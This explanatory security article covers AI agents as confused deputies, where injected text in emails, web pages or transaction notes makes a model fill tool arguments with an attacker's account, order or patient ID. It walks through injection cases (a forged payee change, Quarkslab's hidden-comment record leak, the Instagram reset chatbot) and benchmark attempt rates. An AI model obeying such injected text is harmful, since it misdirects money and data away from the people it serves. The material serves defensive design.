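# Model-generated identifiers and metadata as a confused-deputy risk in AI agents

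## What is a confused deputy, and which fields of a model's output can misdirect it?

A confused deputy is a program that has legitimate authority but, through manipulation or error, uses it for a purpose or on a target that its principal did not authorise. The principal is the person or organisation the program acts for. The term dates from the 1980s and first described ordinary software. Security researchers now also apply it to AI agents, systems in which a language model reads material such as email and picks the next step, which other software carries out. Such an agent can issue a refund, change a customer record or send a message. For each action, the model also writes the values that identify the target, such as an order number, a bank account or an address. If one of those values is wrong, the agent can use permissions it really has to perform the right kind of action on the wrong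 target.

### Hardy's compiler

The term comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which recounts, with inessential details changed, an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory named SYSX. Users could run it and name a file to receive optional debugging output. The staff had also altered the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to (SYSX)STAT, a file in the same directory. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write files in the directory where it was stored.

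The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called (SYSX)BILL. A user learned this name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system with a request to open the file for writing. Because the compiler held the home files license and the file was in its home directory, the operating system allowed the write, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

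Hardy finds a flaw in each obvious fix. The compiler cannot refuse every file in another directory, because users have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It cannot refuse SYSX, because that directory name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and because someone with proper access to SYSX might want output there. Refusing only (SYSX)BILL would leave the other sensitive files in SYSX exposed, and someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote debugging output was correct until the staff gave the compiler the license, for a purpose unrelated to debugging.

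Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the person who ran it and the license, but couldn't tell the operating system which one to use for a given file. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose, so a request to open the billing file on the user's authority would fail. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and files weren't the only things that needed protection. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant the right to write to it.

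The accident was possible because Tymshare's system handled the name of a file separately from the right to write to it. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished*, distinguish designation, which is naming a resource, from authority, which is the ability to access it. In the compiler story, the user designated the file and the operators supplied the authority, and the operating system combined them without any record of whether they belonged together. Knowing a file's name gives nobody a right to the file. The problem arises when a program with its own rights accepts names from people who lack those rights.

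### From text to tool call

An agent's version of the file name is an argument in a tool call. A tool call is a structured request, made of a tool name and argument values, that the model writes and other software, called the host, executes. The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a schema that specifies the tool's arguments and their types. In the cycle that *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes, the model observes its context and proposes a call, the host executes it, and the result joins the context for the next step. Nobody fixes the sequence of calls in advance.

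Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write one step of this cycle as

aₜ ∼ f(· | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ)

Here f is the language model, p is the user's prompt, Trₜ₋₁ is the record of all earlier actions and their results, and Mₜ is what the agent has kept in memory. The model draws the action aₜ, including its arguments, from a probability distribution that depends on all of these. The formula does not tie any argument to a particular source. An account number may come from the user's request, an email quoted in that request, a search result three steps back, or a note saved last week. The model can also produce a number that appears in none of them. As Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Stochastic Deputy*, the user does not choose these values directly, and no one can derive them from the user's identity.

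In indirect prompt injection, an attacker with no access to the agent places text in something the agent will read, and the text steers what the model does. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the system to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may obey. Databases had a similar problem when attackers typed commands into web forms, and developers solved it with queries that keep commands and data separate. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", doubts that anyone will ever fully solve the problem, and advises developers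 to limit what a misled model can do.

Agents often have authority over the same tool that supplies the bad text. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) give the example of an email inbox, which the agent needs permission to read and which can contain an attacker's instructions. They recommend keeping one map of who handed authority to whom and another of where content came from, and consulting both whenever the agent calls a tool.

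Hardy's compiler was predictable, since a patient reader of its source code could have worked out which files it would write and with which permission. Baig and colleagues call the agent a "stochastic deputy" because its behavior cannot be worked out this way. They define such a deputy as one that holds more authority than the current request needs and selects which part to use, makes that selection through a process that can give different results on identical inputs, and receives instructions and data through one channel. Testing gives limited assurance, because an agent that picks the right target in a thousand trials probably has a low error rate, but an attacker can look for an input that the trials did not cover.

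### A refund with six arguments

Consider an online shop that gives its refunds clerks an agent. The clerk has logged in and may refund any order in the shop. The agent reads customers' email and can call one tool that moves money:

`refund(order_id, payout_account, amount, retry_key, reply_to, reason)`

A customer writes that the kettle in order 4417 arrived broken. The clerk tells the agent to refund it. In a correct call, `order_id` is 4417, `payout_account` is the account that paid for the kettle, `amount` is its price, `reply_to` is the customer's address, and `reason` is "item arrived damaged". The `retry_key` is an idempotency key, which lets the payment service recognise a repeated request. If the connection drops and the host resends the request with the same key, the service still pays the customer only once.

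Suppose the only safeguard examines `reason`. It might be a filter that looks for suspicious language or a supervisor who skims the explanations at the end of the day. The kettle did arrive damaged, so the explanation is true and the safeguard passes the call. It would also pass every faulty call in this table, because `reason` is the same in all of them.

| Field | Faulty value | Result |
|---|---|---|
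| `order_id` | 4471 instead of 4417 | The shop records a refund on another customer's purchase |
| `payout_account` | An account named in a forged email | A stranger receives the money |
| `amount` | Ten times the price | The shop overpays |
| `retry_key` | A new value on a repeated request | The shop pays twice |
| `retry_key` | A value left over from another refund | The service treats the request as a repeat and pays nothing |
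| `reply_to` | An outsider's address | A stranger receives the confirmation and any personal details in it |

Checking the form of the other fields adds little. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, studies agents of this sort and gives the example of an account named `acct_ATTACKER_999`. A type schema accepts the name because it is well formed. Whether the shop may pay that account depends on the shop's records, which the schema does not contain.

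A more ambitious safeguard would check whether the action serves the user's task, but this can also miss a swapped value. Siu and colleagues describe a cooking assistant that has been told to buy ingredients and finds the instruction to "use payment method ending in 9876" on a recipe website. The user asked for the purchase, which requires payment, so the action passes. They still class the case as a security violation, because only the user should decide which card to charge. Their formal condition is more lenient. Its clause on sources allows an unauthenticated source whenever the action serves the task, so that the agent can follow a recipe's instruction to bake at 350°F. Taken alone, that clause would also allow the swapped card. Both values come from the same untrusted page, but one sets the oven temperature and the other selects the card to charge, and a check of the action as a whole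 does not detect this difference.

### What the fields select

Structural fields are the arguments that select a target, party, route or operation, as opposed to the text the agent sends or stores. They fall into five classes according to what they select.

Some fields identify a record, such as an order, an invoice, a file or a calendar entry. In the refund call, `order_id` does this. Other fields identify a user or a tenant, which is one of several customer organisations whose data a shared service keeps separate. The refund call has no such field, but if the same software served forty shops, its designer might well add a `shop_id`, and a wrong value there would expose all of a shop's orders instead of a single order.

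Destination fields specify where money, messages or data go. They include `payout_account`, `reply_to`, the recipient of an email and the address of a web request. Other fields identify an agent or a session, and appear where several agents pass work to each other or where a server handles many conversations at once. A wrong value in one of these fields can send a request to an agent with different permissions or attach it to someone else's login.

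The last class, which includes sequence numbers and the `retry_key`, identifies an operation or a retry of one. These fields are easy to overlook because they look like bookkeeping and don't name a person or thing, but they determine whether a payment happens once, twice or never.

The `amount` field is in none of these classes because it sets the size of a transfer without selecting anyone. A shop can cap it with a simple limit, but who wrote the value still matters.

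*Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) draws a similar line with a test that developers can apply to each field. An argument is "authority-bearing" if changing its value can change the principal, the recipient, the resource or the execution authority of the call. In an email tool, the recipient and the attachment are authority-bearing, but the subject and the body are not. In a file-writing tool, the path is authority-bearing, but the content is not. The test catches most structural fields but does not fit a retry key well, because a new key causes a second payment without changing the principal, the recipient or the resource.

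Sorting fields by name does not work well. According to *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026), an argument called `query` may hold harmless search terms in one tool and a command that alters a database in another. A `path` may be the file to overwrite or just a string inside a document, and an `id` may be a free choice among records or a trusted handle, which is a reference issued by the host. For its experiments, *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation* avoided this problem by declaring each argument's role in a table beside the tool's schema. When its software had to infer the roles of 150 arguments from six outside connectors, using names and context, it missed 25.9% of the authority-bearing ones, which would then have skipped the strict check. A company that connects its agent to other companies' tools therefore cannot assume it knows which arguments are dangerous until someone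 has reviewed them.

### The same flaw in web applications

A closely related problem in web development is broken object-level authorization, sometimes called insecure direct object reference. MITRE's *CWE-639*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, illustrates it with invoices. A web page shows a logged-in user a list of their own invoices. When the user picks one, the browser sends its number to the server, which fetches the matching invoice from the database. The code prevents users from inserting database commands into the number field, but it doesn't check whether the invoice belongs to the user. A user who sends a number that isn't on their list can therefore receive someone else's invoice.

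OWASP, a software security foundation, ranked this flaw first in its 2023 list of risks to application programming interfaces (APIs). ISACA's *Reviewing the 2023 OWASP API Top 10* explains that the flaw is so common because the server often does not fully track what the client is doing and relies on the object IDs that the client sends. MITRE's first remedy is to check, at every access, that the user has sufficient privilege for the requested record.

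A tool server that accepts any `order_id` from a model has this flaw too, and the same remedy applies, but it prevents fewer attacks when an agent is involved. In the web case, the logged-in user alters the number, so checking that user's permissions stops the attack. In the refund case, the logged-in user is an honest clerk who is allowed to refund every order in the shop, and the altered number comes from a customer's email by way of the model. The clerk's permissions pass the check, and the server refunds order 4471.

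Baig and colleagues set this out for tenants. Let E(p) be the entitlement of principal p, that is, all the tenants whose data p may access. A conventional service receives a tenant name t with each request, returns the data if t is in E(p), and refuses otherwise. The design rests on an assumption that developers seldom write down: the client program's own code fixes t, so an attacker must change the code or steal a credential to change t. A model's context window offers an easier route. If an attacker can put text there, the data within reach becomes

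Reachable(p) = ⋃ Rows(t), over every t in E(p)

which is everything the user may access, however small the task in hand. For a clerk at one shop that means one shop. In the system that Baig and colleagues study, some users run whole portfolios of properties, and an agent working for one of them could reach every property in the portfolio while each check along the way gave the correct answer.

### Narrow and wide definitions

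Whether the clerk's agent counts as a confused deputy depends on the definition. Siu and colleagues define a confused deputy attack narrowly: the user lacks permission to access a resource, and an agent that has permission accesses it at the user's request. In their example, an employee who is not allowed to see the personnel database asks an agent with administrative access to list everyone's salary, and the agent complies. Under this definition, the refund to order 4471 is not a confused deputy attack, because the clerk had permission. It would fall under indirect prompt injection.

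David C also describes a privileged component acting for someone with fewer privileges, but in this definition the less-privileged party is the attacker. The clerk's case qualifies under this definition because the sender of a forged email cannot issue refunds. The two definitions look alike but lead to different conclusions about the central example because they compare the agent's permissions with those of different parties.

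*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) gives the wide definition: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." Miller and colleagues had taken the same view of Hardy's compiler. In their simplified version, the compiler was fully entitled to write to the billing file, and the fault lay in doing so for the wrong purpose. In Hardy's original, the user had no right to the file, and the operators had granted the license for something else. The original therefore meets both definitions, which may be why they are so easy to confuse.

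The choice matters because each definition suggests a different repair. If the trouble is that an agent has more permissions than its user, the repair is to run the agent with the user's permissions and no others. The employee then gets no salaries. The clerk's agent, however, had no excess over the clerk to remove, and order 4471 still gets its refund. The wide definition covers that case, and it also leaves room for a plain slip, in which no attacker takes part and the model merely transposes two digits. (Dantuluri and Sundi themselves write only of manipulation.)

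Its drawback is that intention is harder to look up than permission. A permission is usually a database entry, but the clerk's intention is in a sentence that may be as loose as "sort out the kettle complaint". Separating the clerk's entitlement, which is every order in the shop, from the task scope, which is the one order this request concerns (4417), can narrow the gap. Dantuluri and Sundi propose a similar standard, under which an agent must be unable to exceed the authority someone explicitly delegated to it, even if an attacker completely controls its output. The standard gives little protection when the delegation is broad, because "any refund this clerk could make" is also an explicit delegation.

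### Three separate questions

When a tool call names a target, the user may not be allowed to act on that target, the user may not have meant it, or the call that runs may differ from the one that was checked. Any of these problems can occur without the others.

A customer who asks the shop's agent directly for a refund on a neighbour's order intends to refund that order but lacks permission, whereas the clerk has permission to refund order 4471 but did not intend to. The last question arises when someone has already reviewed the call. Suppose the clerk sees a confirmation screen with order 4417 and the right account, and clicks "approve". The host then asks the model to write the call again before sending it, and the model fills in an account from the forged email. The clerk had permission to make the refund shown on the screen and intended to make it, but the payment service received a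 different one.

Each question also needs its own evidence. The question about entitlement can be answered from a table of permissions. The question about intention requires a trustworthy record of what the user asked for, which many systems do not keep in a form that software can compare with an order number. For the last question, the host needs a fixed copy of the approved call to compare with the one it is about to execute.

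## Why does a well-formed identifier pass the checks in agent frameworks?

Most developers build agents on a framework, a software library that shows the model its tools, reads the calls it writes and passes each one to the right function. Before a call runs, the host can check whether the agent has the tool, whether the arguments have the right types, whether the text in them is acceptable, and whether the user may perform this action on this object. Only the last check depends on whose account or order the call refers to.

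Suppose the shop's agent can also call `update_payout_account(account)`, which changes the bank account that receives the shop's revenue. A forged email says that the shop has changed banks, and the model proposes `acct_ATTACKER_999`, a fictional account from Mellafe Zuvic's paper.

| Check | What the host consults | Result for `acct_ATTACKER_999` |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tool available? | The menu of tools the developer gave the agent | Passes, because the tool is on the menu |
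| Are the types right? | The tool's schema | Passes, because the account is a text string |
| Is the text acceptable? | A filter's blocked words and patterns | Passes, because an account name contains nothing suspicious |
| May this user apply this action to this object? | The shop's record of its own accounts | Fails, because the shop does not own the account |

Mellafe Zuvic calls the first check capability gating and the last one per-call authorization. ("Capability" here means something the agent can do and is unrelated to the references Hardy favoured.) A developer chooses the available tools once, when assembling the agent, but the host has to authorize every call because whether a call is allowed depends on its argument values. If the host skips this check, it treats the model's output as both the request and the evidence that the request is allowed.

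In *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026), a per-call check receives the organisation, the caller's identity and role, the tool, the arguments, the target and a few counts of recent calls. A separate service applies its rules to this information and returns ALLOW or DENY. Despite its name, the rule group called "authorization" in the paper's example policy governs only which tools a role may use, so any check on the target has to come from another rule. A cap of 100 search results or three calls a minute would not stop the attacker's account either.

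### Three frameworks and their defaults

In June 2026 Mellafe Zuvic audited three general-purpose libraries (LangChain, its companion LangGraph, and LlamaIndex) and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code at fixed versions to find out whether any deterministic check examines the actual argument values after the model writes a call and before the tool acts, and whether the call is refused if the check itself breaks down.

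In the older LangChain design, a parser turns the model's output into a tool name and an input. The dispatcher looks the name up in a table and runs the matching tool. LangGraph does much the same through ToolNode. The code shared by all LangChain tools usually checks the shape of the input first, but nothing checks the values against a policy between that step and execution. Developers can attach callbacks, functions that the framework runs at set moments, but a callback's return value does not reliably stop the call. They can also require a person to approve calls, but this is off by default.

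LlamaIndex builds a similar table, checks that it contains the tool name the model chose, and calls the tool with the model's arguments. The schema describes the shape of those arguments and contains no permissions. If the model names a tool that does not exist, LlamaIndex sends it a "not found" result and raises no security alert. A person can approve a call only if the tool's author wrote an approval step.

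In Stripe's toolkit, the developer lists the actions the agent may take, and the toolkit's Stripe key can be limited to certain operations. Within those limits, the public code forwards whatever the model wrote for the amount, currency, customer, payment, price, quantity and redirect address. An agent that is allowed to issue refunds can therefore refund the wrong person.

Surapani and colleagues describe a case in which the payment service can't catch the mistake. A user asks one agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one of the messages contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the user's task was only to read. The finance agent presents a valid credential, and the service pays. The service can verify who is calling, but it can't detect that a stranger's email caused the call.

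Mellafe Zuvic then tested LangChain for this gap, using real LangChain tools connected to a simulated merchant. The test used a fixed call to `update_payout_account` with the attacker's account in place of a misled model's output. LangChain's normal dispatch changed the payout account to the attacker's. A companion test in LlamaIndex gave the same result.

In the audit, Mellafe Zuvic did not attack any live service or examine the servers that Stripe runs itself, which may have further checks. He does not classify the findings as vulnerabilities in the three products, all of which leave this check to the developers who build on them. An application has the flaw only if its developer connects tools that can change something and adds no check. Mellafe Zuvic does not estimate how many developers do that.

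### How often models write such calls

The missing check matters because models can be led to propose the wrong account. A companion benchmark by Mellafe Zuvic measured how often 27 models attempted an unauthorized action when injected text presented it as a necessary step in the user's task. Twelve cheaper models, the kind suited to high-volume work, attempted it in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for 15 flagship models. Individual results ranged from every trial for gpt-4o-mini to none for gemini-3.1-pro-preview.

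The wording of the injected text made a large difference. Mistral-large attempted the action in 2.7% of trials with a crude instruction and in 45.9% with the task-related version. For Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, the rate rose from 32% to 52% in English but fell from 24% to 4% in Spanish, perhaps because the test setup made it harder for the model to write a valid call.

These attempts took place in a sandbox, where no money could move. One author wrote all the scenarios for the comparison of wordings, each scenario lasted a single turn, and the injected text always arrived by the same route. Several of the models also have successors now. Even so, an average attempt rate of about one in five for the better models is far too high for a shop to treat the model's choice of account as permission, especially since an attacker can send more than one email.

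### ScopeGate's decision on a changed payout account

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a program that sits between the model and the tools. It compares each proposed call with a policy written by the operator, and no language model takes part in the decision. Its rule comes to this:

ALLOW if and only if name ∈ T, and args[k] ∈ Aₖ for every k in K, and 0 ≤ a ≤ c, and the idempotency key is present

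T is the set of tools in the policy, K is the set of arguments the operator restricts for this tool, and Aₖ is the set of permitted values for argument k. The amount is a and its ceiling is c. The amount condition applies only to tools that move money, and the last condition applies only to tools that need a key.

For the forged change of bank account, the procedure runs as follows.

1. **Scope.** ScopeGate looks for `update_payout_account` in the policy and finds it. A tool that the operator had not listed, or a misspelt name, would fail here.
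2. **Allowed values.** The policy permits one value for `account`, which is `acct_MERCHANT_001`. The proposed value is different, so ScopeGate returns DENY and the tool never runs.

If the model had proposed the right account, three stages would remain. The money stage applies to payments and refunds and requires an amount that is an ordinary number between zero and the ceiling. The idempotency stage requires a key, which ScopeGate reads from host-supplied data that the model cannot write to. Finally, ScopeGate refuses any call that has not passed every stage, including one that causes an error in ScopeGate.

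An earlier prototype shows why the money rule checks that an amount lies within a range. The prototype only rejected amounts greater than the ceiling. Computers represent the results of impossible calculations with a special value called NaN, "not a number", and every greater-than or less-than comparison with it is false. NaN therefore passed the prototype's check, but it fails the current one because it doesn't lie within the range.

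The rule covers only the arguments in K. If the shop restricts `payout_account` in its refund tool but not `reply_to`, ScopeGate will let the confirmation go to any address. The published procedure also does not check who the user is. Mellafe Zuvic defines per-call authorization as a decision about a particular user and session, but the algorithm reads the session's data only for the idempotency key. A shop whose clerks have different permissions would have to load a different policy for each clerk.

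### How much the zeros prove

ScopeGate denied the call that LangChain's default dispatch had carried out. It also allowed none of the 48 prepared variations on forbidden calls that Mellafe Zuvic then tried, which included changes of capitalisation, invisible characters, look-alike letters, wrong data types, misspelt tool names, strange amounts and missing keys.

In a second test, a model, GLM-5.2, acted as the attacker for 40 rounds, receiving ScopeGate's reason for each refusal and trying again. ScopeGate denied all 29 of its unauthorized calls. Of the other 11 attempts, nine were malformed and two were harmless calls that ScopeGate correctly allowed. In separate simulations of a payment assistant, glm-4.5-air and gpt-4o-mini attempted the forbidden payout in all ten trials, as did Latam-GPT in a similar scenario, but no payout went through.

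The test set is small, and the person who designed ScopeGate also wrote it. But a larger sample would add little on the central point, because a comparison with a list of one account gives the same answer every time. The risk is programming mistakes like the one with NaN, and 48 cases can find only the mistakes that someone thought of. Mellafe Zuvic lists longer attacks, timing tricks and attempts to corrupt the policy through other agents as untested.

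There is less evidence on how often ScopeGate refuses legitimate calls. It refused none of ten made by two models, but with so few trials, the true rate of wrongful refusals could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. A shop would soon turn ScopeGate off if it blocked that many legitimate refunds.

### Who may write the policy

ScopeGate depends on checking the account that the model proposes against a list that the model cannot write or extend. If the model could change that list, an injected email that altered the proposed account could alter the list too.

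Mellafe Zuvic applies this requirement to the policy's whole history, so no part of the policy may come from a model's output, whether it was drafted weeks earlier, loaded at the start of the session or refreshed later. Suppose the shop has another agent that reads suppliers' email and updates the address book. If the operator later imports the address book as the list of approved accounts, a forged account from an old email becomes approved, and ScopeGate will pass it every time.

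The policy also needs protection where it is stored. ScopeGate's tests ran inside the application, but Mellafe Zuvic argues that ScopeGate works equally well elsewhere, as long as every call that can change something goes through it and the model cannot reach the policy. Both conditions may fail if the agent can edit files or run commands on the same machine. *aiAuthZ* (2026) therefore puts the policy, the users' keys and the stored secrets on a separate machine, and gives the agent no credentials to read or change them. Its rules can restrict file paths, web addresses and recipients, and by default it denies any tool that the policy does not mention.

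A gate of this kind works the same way whatever caused the bad call. Mellafe Zuvic makes this point about models secretly trained to misbehave, and it applies equally to a model that copied the wrong account by mistake.

### Where fixed lists stop working

A list with one member suits the shop's own bank account, which seldom changes, but refunds go to thousands of customers. If the operator listed every customer's account, ScopeGate would block payments to strangers but would still allow a refund for order 4417 to go to the account that paid for order 4471, because the order and the account are each on their own list. The shop needs a rule that a refund must return to the account that paid for the order. ScopeGate cannot express this rule because it tests each argument separately, but a few lines of ordinary code can enforce it by looking up the original payment.

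A new payee is harder to check because there is no earlier payment to look up. When a supplier really does change banks, its email may look exactly like a forged one, and a fixed list blocks both requests.

*Agentao* (2026), a framework for running agents under a policy, adds a third outcome. Its decision function takes the tool, the arguments, the current state and the policy, and returns ALLOW, DENY or PROMPT, where PROMPT means asking a person. The shop could pay known accounts automatically and ask the clerk about new ones. This helps only if the clerk can check the account against a source other than the email, such as by calling a telephone number already on file, because the account number on the screen will match the one in the forged email.

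*MetaPermit* (2026) uses a model for part of the check. In its example, Alice has asked her agent to pay Bob, but the agent proposes a transfer to Eve's account. A separate model reads Alice's request, a trusted description of the tool, the arguments and the results of earlier calls. It then picks values for a fixed set of attributes, including one for whether the argument fits the request. An ordered list of rules turns those values into a decision. The rules deny the transfer to Eve and return the reason to the agent, and a corrected call with Bob's account passes.

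This design can accept a payee who is on no list, and it tests what Alice meant, which ScopeGate does not attempt. But it gives up ScopeGate's main protection, because a model now supplies facts that the decision depends on, and the earlier results it reads can contain injected text. *MetaPermit* argues that it is harder for an attacker to produce attribute values that together satisfy every condition of an allow rule than to persuade a model to say "allow". That is a reasonable argument for preferring this design to a model that decides alone, but the fixed list is still safer for a payout account that changes once in five years.

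### A medical assistant that never checks the patient

For some tools, the host can already get the right value from the user's login. The security company Quarkslab built a deliberately flawed medical assistant to show what happens when a tool ignores the login. John Doe, patient 1 in the database, logs in and chats with the assistant, which runs on Claude 3 Haiku. The model can call `get_patient_medical_history(patient_id)`, which reads the database with the application's own access to every patient's records and returns the record for whatever number it is given.

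In a Quarkslab test, a user logged in as John Doe asked for another patient's history and received it. The application had verified his login before the chat began, and the patient number was well formed. Quarkslab then added a sentence to the system prompt saying that the model could access records only for the logged-in patient, and the same request failed. But when John Doe supplied a web page about a diabetes study, with a hidden comment saying that the analysis required patient 2's full history, the model fetched that record.

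This case meets even Siu and colleagues' narrow definition of a confused deputy attack, because John Doe has no right to patient 2's record but the agent does. The new instruction only made the model less likely to use the agent's access on his behalf, without changing what either of them has a right to access.

Quarkslab fixed the tool so that, before fetching anything, it compares the requested number with the user's number in the login session and rejects the request if they differ. A shorter version removes the number from the tool's arguments and reads it from the session. When Quarkslab restored the original, weaker instructions and repeated the attack with the hidden comment, the tool rejected the request.

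The comparison is simple because each patient is allowed to see only one record. A doctor with 300 patients would need a table of permissions, and the hidden comment could still direct the assistant to the wrong record among those 300.

### Flaws in deployed products

Quarkslab made its assistant vulnerable on purpose, but several real products were released without the same check. One is MCPHub, which manages servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. *CVE-2026-79750* (2026), an entry in the OSV database of software vulnerabilities, reports that MCPHub checked who owned a server before listing it or letting a user edit its settings, but not before running its tools. Any logged-in user could therefore run tools on other people's servers, including servers missing from that user's own list. Those tools could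 read files and use the owners' keys for cloud services. Version 1.0.30 fixed the flaw.

A similar flaw affected n8n-MCP, which lets agents work with automated workflows on the n8n platform. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54052* (2026) reports that when several tenants shared a server, a logged-in tenant could read or delete the others' backups. Some of these backups contained authorization headers that give access to further services. The advisory rates the flaw's severity 9.9 out of 10 and classifies it partly under CWE-639, the weakness that MITRE illustrates with invoices. In both products, a logged-in user could exploit the flaw directly, without misleading a model.

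GitLab's *GHSA-8g7g-hmwm-6rv2* (2026) describes an earlier flaw in n8n-MCP, where the server inserted workflow IDs into web addresses without validating them. A caller could write an ID that changed the address, making the server send a request with its own key to a part of n8n that the caller was not supposed to reach. A format check restricting the characters in an ID would have stopped this, but not the backup flaw, which a caller could exploit with an ordinary ID.

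The largest case with published figures involved an AI-assisted support tool that Meta ran for people locked out of their Instagram accounts. According to The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta's own AI chatbot*, an attacker asked the assistant to add a new email address to the victim's account. The assistant sent a code to that address, the attacker typed the code into the chat, and a button for resetting the password appeared. The code showed that the attacker could read the new mailbox, but nothing in the process established that the mailbox belonged to the account's owner.

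The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected by the Instagram breach, which began on 17 April 2026 and was discovered on 31 May. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from This Week in Security, treats that figure as a minimum. In its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta calls its count of 37 for that state an upper bound because the rightful owners may have made some of the logins. Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, kept attackers out even after a password reset.

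The Next Web blames the chatbot for treating whoever was typing as the account owner, but Meta says in its letter that the tool "worked properly" and that a bug in a separate code path failed to compare the address supplied with the one on file. Meta does not explain in the letter whether a model wrote the address into a tool call or ordinary code copied it from the chat, so the incident is weak evidence about models. In both versions, the system had authority to reset any password and accepted a valid email address as the destination without checking whose it was. Meta disabled the tool and promised to add the missing comparison before bringing it back.

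## How can injected text change the target of an action the user asked for?

The forged email in the last section was meant to make the agent change the shop's bank account, which the user had not requested. An attacker can also alter an action the user did request. Wang, Ma and colleagues call this parameter poisoning in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (2026). The agent performs the intended action, but the attacker's text determines one or more of its arguments, such as the recipient, the amount or the location.

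*CounterSteer* (2026), which proposes a defence against injection, distinguishes two kinds of attack. In a "tool hijack", the agent calls a tool of the attacker's choosing. In "parameter manipulation", it calls the legitimate tool with the attacker's content in one argument. A defender can look for a hijack by checking for calls that don't belong to the task. This check doesn't catch parameter manipulation, and an unexpected value is weak evidence of an attack because agents routinely fill in values they find along the way.

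### One transfer, step by step

Suppose the shop's clerk tells the agent to pay this month's invoice from Hartley Packaging. The shop has paid Hartley for years and keeps Hartley's account number in a payee record that outsiders cannot edit.

1. The agent fetches the payee record, which gives an account ending in 2210.
2. It opens the invoice and finds the amount due, £640.
3. It lists recent transactions to make sure nobody has already paid. One of them is a payment of a few pence from a stranger, and its description says that Hartley has moved to an account ending in 9034.
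4. The model treats the description as the latest information and writes a transfer of £640 to the account ending in 9034.
5. The host confirms that the agent has the transfer tool, that the arguments have the right types and that the clerk may pay suppliers. The bank then sends the money to the stranger.

The attacker never touched the payee record, and the clerk had both requested a payment to Hartley and had permission to make it.

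*How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test in which the security company Blue41 put an injection in the description field of a €0.02 transfer. When the recipient asked the assistant about recent transactions, the injected text reached the model and caused it to produce a phishing message in the chat. It did not change a payee.

### FactAuthBench

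Wang and colleagues built FactAuthBench, a set of 144 paired cases, to measure parameter poisoning. It extends AgentDojo, a widely used simulation in which agents handle banking, travel, Slack messages and office work. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) describes AgentDojo as having 97 user tasks and 629 security tests. Each FactAuthBench pair runs one user task twice, first with no attacker and then with the attacker's text in something the agent reads.

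The attacker can write email bodies, reviews, transaction notes and similar content, and may know the user's task and the tools' public descriptions. The attacker cannot alter the user's request, the system's instructions, the tools or any protected record. Assuming the attacker knows the task is generous, since a real attacker would often have to guess what the user will ask for. An attack succeeds if the attacker's text causes a tool call to run with the value the attacker wanted. That value can be an amount as well as an account, so the results cover more than wrong targets.

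With no defence, 93.06% of attacks succeeded against Qwen3.6-27B, a mid-sized model from Alibaba, and 57.64% against GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Qwen completed 90.28% of its tasks when there was no attacker, but only 3.47% under attack.

Wang and colleagues then tested seven existing defences and their own, AuthorityFlow, on the same cases. In the table, "success" is the share of attacks that worked, "clean" is the share of tasks completed when there was no attacker, and "attacked" is the share completed when there was one. All figures are percentages of the 144 cases.

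| Defence | Qwen success | GPT-4o success | Qwen clean | GPT-4o clean | Qwen attacked | GPT-4o attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.06 | 57.64 | 90.28 | 81.94 | 3.47 | 27.78 |
| Sandwiching | 72.22 | 52.08 | 91.67 | 83.33 | 20.83 | 34.72 |
| Spotlighting | 69.44 | 59.72 | 92.36 | 84.72 | 25.69 | 30.56 |
| IPIGuard | 47.92 | 67.36 | 70.83 | 81.94 | 16.67 | 20.14 |
| AttriGuard | 73.61 | 46.53 | 86.11 | 76.39 | 14.58 | 34.03 |
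| CaMeL | 0.69 | 2.08 | 43.75 | 39.58 | 29.17 | 26.39 |
| DRIFT | 39.58 | 37.50 | 86.11 | 79.86 | 44.44 | 36.81 |
| MELON | 79.17 | 43.06 | 86.81 | 79.17 | 2.78 | 25.00 |
| AuthorityFlow | 9.03 | 5.56 | 82.64 | 73.61 | 27.08 | 20.83 |
| AuthorityFlow with purification | 9.03 | 5.56 | 84.72 | 75.00 | 58.33 | 60.42 |

### Why most of the defences miss it

Sandwiching repeats the user's request after each tool result, and Spotlighting marks outside text so that the model can recognise it as data. Both help a model stay on the user's task, but in the Hartley transfer the model never leaves that task. A sentence giving an account number already looks like data, so marking it as data does little to discredit it.

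MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request masked and compares the tool calls. A call that still appears in the masked run probably comes from injected text. But the agent pays Hartley because the clerk asked it to, so the transfer may well be missing from that run. AttriGuard replays steps to find out whether untrusted text caused a tool call, but the clerk's request is enough to explain why the agent made a transfer at all.

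DRIFT does better, perhaps because it also derives constraints on the arguments from the user's request, but more than a third of the attacks still get past it. The request often doesn't contain the value needed to check an argument. For example, "pay this month's invoice" doesn't specify the amount or the account.

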